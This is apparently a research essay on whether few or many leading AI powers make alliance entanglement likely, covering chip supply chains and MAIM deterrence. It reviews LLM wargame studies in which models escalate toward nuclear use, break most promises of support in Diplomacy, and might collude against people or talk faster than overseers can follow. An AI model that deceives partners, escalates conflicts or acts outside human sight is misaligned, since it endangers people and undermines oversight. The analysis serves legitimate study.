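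These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. They also don't measure time. If scores on a test rise by 4% a year, a 3% gap is a lag of nine months. Nine months is also the upper figure in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported in November that Chinese models might fall behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), called the gap "narrow and fragile".

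No third state is close to the United States and China in AI. AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Index* lists 50 leading models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. China is far behind the United States in private AI investment, with $12.4 billion to the United States' $285.9 billion in the Stanford figures, although this comparison leaves out state funding.

There are more leading AI companies than leading states, and their number is less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious American leaders, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are among the strongest in China. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Brundage suggests minimum security standards for "the five to ten most capable projects". But a world with ten leading companies in two countries is not multipolar in Waltz's sense.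 A company can sign contracts with partners, but if an enemy sabotages its data centre or steals its models, it has to rely on a government to fight for it.

Companies can still draw additional states into a dispute. As Brundage notes, one country may operate a data centre in another. An attack on it would harm both countries, and either might respond. Counting only the leading states would miss this possible route to entanglement.

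Leading in AI is also different from being a great power. South Korea could become a leader in AI without acquiring an army to match America's or China's, and Russia could remain a great military power with weak AI. Waltz's argument applies to leading AI states only to the extent that AI capability determines whether a state can defend itself.

### Chips from smaller countries

The United States, the stronger of the two AI leaders, relies on factories and machines in much smaller countries, although Waltz expected a superpower to manage without its allies. Brundage describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands to produce most of the world's advanced AI computing power. Japan supplies many of the materials.

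| Stage | Main suppliers to the United States | China's main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei and other Chinese companies |
| Machines that print the circuits | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Older ASML machines and Chinese ones |
| Manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung well behind | SMIC |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | CXMT |
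| Light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers | Largely Japanese companies | Chinese suppliers, weaker at the advanced end |

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat Taiwan as the sole source of high-end AI chips and urge the United States to build factories at home. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write more cautiously that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. On either description, the United States could not quickly replace Taiwan's chips.

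China is in a different position because American-led controls already deny it the best chips and the machines to make them. Some Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Brundage cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that they had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad. Others use limited computing power more efficiently, though Bloomberg Intelligence thinks this may reduce performance somewhat. But China's main response has been to build its own industry. Waltz expected this kind of internal balancing from a superpower, though China was forced into it because it had no reliable foreign supplier.

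The United States therefore seems to be the more dependent of the two, even though it is ahead. Its dependence on Taiwan resembles what Snyder calls direct dependence, except that it needs factories rather than troops. Its indirect dependence is probably smaller than it looks, because if China seized the factories, it would still need Dutch engineers to service the machines and Japanese companies to supply the chemicals. China could therefore stop the chips from reaching America much more easily than it could use the factories itself.

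Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West more than China. This suggests that export controls have the side effect of giving China less reason to avoid a war, since the less it can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the chip factories stop. But this is an inference about one motive among many. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and China would lose far more than chips in a war.

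### How fast the loss would be felt

A country that loses a supplier keeps the chips it has already installed. Suppose that a leading state has 100 units of computing power and adds 60 a year, 48 of them from one ally's factories. Its rival has 60 units and adds 30 a year from its own. (The figures are invented, and ignore the wearing out of old chips.)

| | Leader with the ally's factories | Leader without them | Rival |
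|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| After six months | 130 | 106 | 75 |
| After three years | 280 | 136 | 150 |

Without the ally, the leader falls behind after a little over two years. Unlike a state that loses an army in the middle of a war, it has some time to ration chips or build factories, though an advanced factory takes years to build and would need the same foreign machines.

A world with two leading AI states can therefore still produce entanglement. A small state can be worth a war to a superpower if it makes something the superpower can't replace in time, much like the ally whose ports carried a large part of its partner's forces. In Waltz's defence, the ally's factories give it little freedom to be reckless. Taiwan could not fight China alone, so it would take seriously an American warning that it might have to. The more plausible danger is that China attacks or blockades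 Taiwan without much provocation and the United States fights partly for the chips. That would be entanglement, and perhaps chain-ganging, but not entrapment.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. They don't try to separate the effect of Taiwan's chips from that of the older dispute over the island's status, and there may be no way to do so before a crisis happens.

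Building chip factories at home would reduce America's loss if Taiwan fell, and so give it less reason to go to war. It might also make American support less certain. Taiwan would then have more reason to fear abandonment, and China might be more willing to test whether America would defend the island. Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on how much of the American commitment rests on chips.

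### Supply coalitions and middle powers

The United States has tried to organise its suppliers through a partnership called Pax Silica. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported in June that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had signed up, bringing the number of supporting countries to more than 20, and that the United States had committed $50 million in foreign assistance. In November, ten countries signed a declaration in San Francisco agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

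This is external balancing in a loose sense, but unlike a defence pact, it does not commit its supporters to fight. The money is also modest. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and notes that it is unclear how the partners will finance and monitor them. The fund would be less than a thousandth of a year's private AI investment in the United States.

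The Dutch case shows how a small partner can matter. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, called the country an important addition because ASML is one of the main bottlenecks in making chips, but reported continuing tension over restrictions in the American MATCH Act. The Netherlands could hurt the United States without changing sides if ASML sold China machines that Washington wants to withhold. A company with a near-monopoly, unlike the followers in Waltz's account, can have an eager customer on the other side.

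*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle powers" for advanced economies outside the two jurisdictions where developers build frontier models, and reports a dispute over what such countries can achieve. Their options seem to differ widely. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have something the leaders need and can bargain with it. A country that controls no such bottleneck can join a coalition, buy from both leaders while they allow it, or try to pool resources with others. Such a country is closer to the minor ally in Waltz's account, whose loss a superpower could easily bear.

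### Whether a small lead is decisive

States tend to commit to allies early when they think attack is easy, and to wait when they think defence is easier. In AI, the nearest equivalent is whether governments think a lead will last. If they think a small lead will soon give one state lasting dominance, they can't risk losing even a few months, and have reason to promise a chip-producing ally full support in advance. If they think a state that falls behind can catch up, they can wait to see who started a crisis and how far the attacker means to go. Applying the argument to AI is an inference, since Christensen and Snyder wrote about armies.

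Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how a lead in AI could become decisive. They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state only months ahead might then improve its systems so quickly that it reached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before its rivals could respond.

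*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts a similar fear into a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do most cognitive work as well as people. It starts with a nuclear standoff. Striking first is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from nuclear war if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize has to be worth 1,020 to justify a strike if π is 50%, and 9,100 if π is 10%. A side that can retaliate keeps π low, so both sides can safely wait. Waiting isn't safe in the model's AGI race, because the state that comes second has nothing to retaliate with and also suffers the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI.

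Critics doubt the model's assumption that the first state to reach AGI dominates everyone else completely. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not remove a nuclear state's ability to destroy some of an attacker's cities. The defender can use decoys, hide its weapons or deliver them in other ways, and the attacker can't test its plan under real conditions. Rendall and colleagues add that spies might soon erase any advantage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development.

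The gap narrowed rapidly in 2026, which gives some support to those who think laggards can catch up. It is weaker evidence about a recursion, which would be a new situation. Fearon's argument seems more important because it would hold even if one state pulled far ahead. A country that can still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons may lose a great deal by falling behind in AI, but it need not fear for its survival.

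Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same collection, warning that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) identifies wide differences in belief as a source of trouble, since some states may treat the race as winner-take-all while others do not. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient so that the country could ride out a rival's lead or an attack. In the joining rule, resilience lowers L, the loss from an ally's fall, which makes waiting safer.

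Chips complicate the analogy because an ally's factories take time to add to the supply. In the invented example above, they make much less difference after six months than after three years. If leaders expect the race to end within months, the chips already in their data centres may decide it, and the ally's future output hardly matters. A belief in quick victory should therefore lead to early commitment only if the race is close enough for a few months of supply to change the outcome. With a gap of about 3%, leaders might well believe it is that close.

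In 1914, Germany had no reason to fear Austria-Hungary's success against Serbia. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state began a recursion, even its allies would have reason for grave concern, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Two leading AI states in the same alliance might then watch each other almost as closely as they watched their rival, and be less willing to give each other unconditional support.

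### One crisis with two leading states and with five

Suppose that A, a leading AI state, gets most of its advanced chips from B, a small ally. A's rival, also a leading AI state, blockades B. A would lose 80 units of value if B fell, compared with 5 if B had no chip factories. A would lose 30 by fighting. B has a 20% chance of surviving without enough help and a 70% chance with it. If A's help is what makes the total enough, it reduces A's expected loss by 0.5 × 80 = 40, which is more than the 30 A would lose by fighting.

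In the first version, A and its rival are the only leading states. The second version adds D, E and F, three more leading states that also buy chips from B and would lose as much as A if it fell. Nothing else changes. The result depends on how many leading states it takes to save B:

| | Two leading states | Five leading states |
|---|---|---|
| One helper is enough | A fights | A stays out if it sees more than a 25% chance that another state will help |
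| B needs two helpers | A stays out | A fights if D does |

In the top row, extra leading states make A less likely to fight. With only two leading states, A knows that nobody else can save B. With five, A's help is wasted if D, E or F would have acted anyway, and once the chance of that exceeds 25%, the expected value of A's help falls below 30. D, E and F can reason in the same way, so B may get no help from any of the four.

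The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. With two leading states, A can't save B alone and has no reason to try. With five, A still won't go first, but if D enters the war, A's help becomes worth 40 and A follows. D can therefore bring A into the war by entering first. A has more reason to follow if it also needs D for its own safety. Suppose D's defeat would mean a further loss of 60 for A, and A's help would also raise D's chance of avoiding defeat by 0.5. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 140 = 70, and A would fight even if its losses from the war were twice as large.

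This is the choice between buck-passing and chain-ganging. Governments would choose partly on their beliefs about leads in AI, since a government that expects to lose the race within months can't wait to see whether D will act. The number of leading states also limits the size of the war, which can involve at most two of them in the first version and all five in the second.

All of this is inferred from the theory, using invented numbers, and the cost of war is the least realistic of them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could do far more harm than losing any supply of chips. But governments can respond to a blockade by helping B in ways that fall short of war, and they might take those first steps without intending to end up at war.

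### The case for few AI powers and for more

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives an argument for fewer leaders. At present, an agreement between governments to restrain dangerous AI mainly requires the United States and China. If AI development spread to more countries, more governments would have to agree. If more states also stopped aligning with either of the two, the leaders could no longer simply bring their allies into an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same approach. Its draft treaty starts with the United States and China on an executive council and allows for other states with special leverage over AI, but states that a small number of parties keeps the agreement responsive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states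 and companies to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

These proposals rely on something close to Waltz's view of bipolar alliances, in which the leaders decide and their followers go along. Friction with the Netherlands over chipmaking machines suggests that followers that control key parts of the supply chain would need persuading. Still, persuading a handful of suppliers is probably easier than reaching agreement among five equals.

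*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for more than one AI power, because rivals would try to stop any state that sought to monopolise superintelligence. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper calls its approach a "Multipolar Strategy", but uses "multipolar" to mean that no one state has a monopoly. A world with only the United States and China would qualify, so the paper gives no reason to prefer five AI powers to two.

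Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects would keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja report the main objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and the threat might fail to deter because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. David Abecassis objected that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

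Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that the race creates the danger of early attacks with or without their proposal. The second point is fair, but normalizing sabotage could still make it more frequent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

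More AI powers would probably make MAIM harder to run. Each of five powers would have four rivals to watch, rather than the one it would have if there were only two powers. If each rival had a 5% chance a year of sabotaging a harmless project by mistake, the project's yearly risk would rise from 5% with one rival to about 19% with four. Some of the projects sabotaged by mistake would also belong to another state's ally. On the other hand, a state bidding for dominance would face more rivals able to stop it, so a successful monopoly would be less likely.

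States that trail in AI may be as dangerous as those that lead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with weak AI but a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack the other over AI, since leaders may not take superintelligence seriously and an attack on a nuclear power is hard to justify. They allow that either might take the risk if a rival's intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

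### Racing and cutting corners

A separate argument is that competition makes developers careless. Brundage writes that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom that ends with people losing control of AI. Competition could have these effects without any alliance, even between two companies in the same city.

The belief that a small lead is decisive contributes to both dangers, because it encourages developers to rush and states to make early promises to allies. But corner-cutting depends largely on how many developers are competing and how closely, while entanglement depends on which states need each other. If the United States merged all its AI companies into one national project, fewer developers would be competing, but there would still be two leading states, and the United States would need Taiwan's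 factories as much as before.

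## What experiments show when AI systems form alliances

Governments still decide whether to fight for the foreign chip factories they depend on, but AI systems might one day make such decisions, choosing partners and joining conflicts without waiting for people. Since 2023, researchers have had language models play states in simulations of 1914, in invented nuclear crises and in the board game Diplomacy. None of these experiments tests Waltz's claim directly, but several test part of it.

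### Which premises carry over

In Waltz's account, great powers needed their allies' armies. An AI system would more likely need computing power, electricity, money, access to other computers, or people willing to act for it. A partner that matters only for its skills is easy to replace if the system can get another copy of the same model. Hardware is a more likely source of lasting dependence because nobody can copy a data centre. The system must also have a goal that losing its partner would set back. Waltz could assume that states want to survive, but an AI system with a narrow task might have no reason to defend a partner or preserve itself.

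Glenn Snyder assumed that wars develop too fast for states to form an alliance after the fighting starts. AI systems might agree on terms in seconds, so they could wait for a slower attack, such as the seizure of a data centre, before choosing partners. A cyberattack might be over in seconds, too soon for them to do this. Fast communication could also help allies restrain each other. Bethmann Hollweg had a day or two to talk Austria-Hungary out of a general war. Two AI systems could exchange thousands of messages in that time, though their owners could not follow them.

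Copies of one model might act alike, and two copies with the same goals should have little reason to drag each other into unwanted conflicts. But copies can serve different owners, and then their goals may differ. *Worse Together* (2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, tested settings in which users' requests competed for shared resources. Teams in which each user had a separate agent got worse results than a single agent serving everyone. The study compared one agent with many and did not test alliances.

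*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) helps show how closely identical agents follow one another. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups running on the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. Gemini's average rose from 5.50 to 7.25, while agents running on Haiku made the same choice whatever number they saw.

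Suppose four leading AI systems each have a 50% chance of helping an ally under attack. If they decide independently, there is a 6% chance that none helps and a 6% chance that all do. If they always decide alike, each of those chances rises to 50%. Similar models could therefore make both buck-passing and chain-ganging more extreme, even if the average system fought no more often.

### Replaying 1914

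Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models play eight countries after the assassination that began the July crisis. Each model received a profile of its country's army, economy, history and aims, with the names disguised. It could then mobilise, send messages, sign treaties, form alliances or declare war. Seven runs with GPT-4 gave these results:

| Event | Runs |
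|---|---|
| Alliances between Britain and France, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and Russia and Serbia | 7 of 7 |
| Austria-Hungary at war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany at war with Russia | 7 of 7 |
| France at war with Germany | 5 of 7 |
| Britain at war with Germany | 1 of 7 |

Hua and colleagues had no comparison runs in which alliances were impossible, so it is unclear whether alliances spread the war, as the results suggest. France had its own grievance against Germany, the loss of Alsace-Lorraine, and might have attacked without an ally. Britain allied itself with France in every run but fought Germany in only one, though in some runs it declared war on Austria-Hungary instead. With only seven runs, France's true rate of war with Germany could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

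Hua and colleagues also tried other starting events, running each three times. A naval clash between Britain and Germany led to war in one run, and a fight between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles led to a general war in two. In the war between Britain and Germany, France and Austria-Hungary joined alongside their partners, while Russia signed non-intervention treaties with both sides. This is the study's clearest case of states drawing their allies into a war, but it comes from a single run.

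In three runs with no event to start a crisis, the countries still formed two blocs and mobilised, but none of the runs ended in war. Hua and colleagues took this as a sign that a major war was inevitable. The runs fit better with the view that alliances spread wars more readily than they start them.

Changing the countries' strength made little difference. Germany entered the war at about the same time with a third of its army, and tripling France's army did not make it more willing to fight. A weaker Germany would need Austria-Hungary more but would also have more to fear from war, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The models may also have made little use of the numbers, in which case their behaviour is little evidence for or against a theory based on relative strength.

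### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, with one model playing all of them in each run. They tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 14 turns each time. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored how far it escalated.

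All five models escalated to some degree. When there was no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 escalated less, and GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, was far more likely to use nuclear weapons.

An average score can't show whether a nation joined a war to help an ally. Starting with an invasion did not consistently make the other nations more violent. Compared with the peaceful start, the violent share of GPT-3.5's actions fell from 2.0% to 0.6%, while Llama 2's rose from 2.6% to 4.8%. The experiment also always used eight nations, so it can't show how the number of nations affects their behavior.

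### Newer models in Diplomacy and crisis games

The board game Diplomacy is a closer match for alliance politics. Seven players each control a European power in the period before the First World War and negotiate before moving their armies and fleets. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model.

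A closer study of four models found that France broke 66–76% of its promises to support another player's forces, but only 10–30% of its promises to stay neutral. On this evidence, an AI ally is more likely to abandon its partner than to follow it into disaster. However, the models often gave invalid support orders, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. Another language model judged which promises France had kept, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

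Alliances may have held back OpenAI's o3. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggested that good relations made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory.

At least one Diplomacy system has committed more fully to an alliance. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a human player describes how Diplodocus, a system Meta built in 2022 for games without messages, opened as Germany by going "all in" on one alliance. The player copies a milder version of this opening because the full one feels like too much of a commitment.

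In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises, each between two nuclear powers. Allies appeared only in the background but still affected the models' reasoning. Claude, playing a declining power, justified one escalation by writing that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". American officials reasoned similarly about Vietnam.

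No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which is a bad sign for allies hoping to persuade one another to settle. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in scenarios with one, on a scale that ended at 1,000. This resembles the effect that Christensen and Snyder attributed to expecting a quick war, though Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios.

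Other studies found more caution. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations and found that the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, coordination and lower risk. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven older models on 100 scenarios about alliances. All seven usually preferred balancing against a threat to alternatives such as buck-passing. But balancing was always one of the two options and could mean either arming or finding allies, so the result does not show how much the models would rely on partners.

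In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play six parties to the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Adl and Williams wanted to know why allies hesitate to confront their strongest member when each can hope that another will do it, which is a form of buck-passing where the threat comes from an ally.

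### Two agents against three

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did vary the number of parties. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. An agent did best by attacking alone and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. Each model played 20 games with two agents and 20 with three. The table shows how many games ended in war:

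| Model | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 81% |

Some increase is inevitable because a third agent adds another possible attacker. But if the agents had attacked independently and as often as in the two-agent games, the overall figure would have risen only to about 71%. The agents also became more aggressive. In the three-agent games 62% of them attacked, compared with 49% in the two-agent games.

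This supports the view that more parties make each one more afraid of being attacked. It does not show chain-ganging, because the agents had no allies or military strength and could not choose whom to attack. They also could not stay out of a war, since any agent's attack harmed even those that did nothing. In 59 of the 65 three-agent wars, the attack came in the first period, before any agent could have followed another into war. Letting two agents exchange messages cut the share of games ending in war from 65% to 42.5%, but Chupilkin did not test this with three.

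The number of AI systems could affect other dangers besides chain-ganging. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. With more leading systems, more pairs could fight and more parties would have to coordinate, but collusion against people would probably be harder to arrange and keep secret. Two leading systems might therefore be less likely than a larger group to drag each other's partners into a conflict, but more able to collude.

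### Whether models repeat what they have read

Language models are trained on many accounts of 1914, so their simulations may reproduce history instead of responding to the situation. To test this, Hua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the war never happened, and its simulations still ended in a world war. They also restored the real names and instructed the models to follow history. With all three models tested, the alliances then matched the historical ones almost perfectly, whereas they varied a good deal when the names were disguised.

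These tests make it less likely that the models simply recited history, but their knowledge of history could still have influenced the results in subtler ways. GPT-3.5 was a poor choice for the first test because its simulations already made little sense. For example, Britain declared war on France. GPT-4 produced the convincing results, and it could have recognised Britain under any name from the description of a small island with the world's largest navy.

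Asking about recent events avoids this problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models whether NATO would formally enter the war with Iran after two missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus on 1 March. Claude Sonnet 4.6 thought it unlikely, because NATO acts by consensus and Iran had not directly attacked a member. The model could not have read how that war ended. But it was predicting what governments would do, which is different from deciding whether to join a war.

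Abstract games leave out the history of 1914, but models can still draw on theories from their training data. GPT-5 justified attacking in Chupilkin's game with textbook terms from game theory, and models were presumably trained on Waltz and his critics too. A model trained on theories of war that behaves as they predict is therefore weak evidence that the theories are true of states. Rivera and colleagues suspected a similar effect, since scholars write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate.

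The objection matters less if the question is how AI systems themselves would behave, since a system that joins a war because it learned from history books that allies do so has still joined the war. The question is then whether it would behave the same way outside a game and with different instructions. Instructions can change behavior a great deal. In WarAgent, prompts that encouraged aggression produced declarations of war in the first round, while cautious prompts produced none in ten rounds. Duffy and colleagues rewrote a small model's prompt and cut the share of its orders that kept forces in place from 59% to 24%.

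### An experiment that would test the claim

No study has both let allies draw in other parties and varied the number of leading parties while holding total capability fixed:

| Study | Parties | Did alliances draw in others? | Number varied with total capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 8 | Apparently, but with no comparison runs without alliances | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | 8 | Main results did not measure it | No |
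| Duffy and colleagues | 7 | Not measured | No |
| Payne | 2 | Allies did not play | No |
| Chupilkin | 2 or 3 | No alliances | Number varied, but agents had no set capability |

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls the study of how such agents form coalitions "conspicuously absent from the literature". A direct test would nevertheless be fairly simple to run. It could use eight AI agents in every game, four on each side, so that adding leading agents would not also add more agents that might attack. Each side would always have 60 units of strength. Only the division of those units and the importance of the threatened ally would change:

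| Leading agents in the game | Strengths on each side | Threatened ally | Strength left if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45, 5, 5, 5 | A minor ally | 55 |
| 2 | 45, 5, 5, 5 | A minor ally that supplies the leader, whose loss disables 20 of the leader's units | 35 |
| 4 | 25, 25, 5, 5 | A minor ally | 55 |
| 4 | 25, 25, 5, 5 | A leading ally | 35 |

The main measure would be how often a leading agent on the threatened ally's side joins the war. If the number of leading agents matters in itself, this should happen more often in the third row than in the first, and more often in the fourth than in the second. If only dependence matters, the rates should be similar in the first and third rows, and in the second and fourth.

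Researchers would need to run each version with and without alliances to see which agents would have fought anyway. The threatened ally should start the quarrel in some games and be the victim in others, to separate entrapment from other entanglement. Researchers should also record how often allies start wars, since a reckless ally may count on support that never comes. Before each decision, the agents could state their estimates of the quantities in the joining rule, though these may not drive their choices.

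Some games could replace countries with companies sharing computing power to reduce the influence of history. Others could mix different models to see whether copies of the same model join or stay out together. If leading agents joined 50% of the time in one version and 65% in another, researchers would need about 170 games of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
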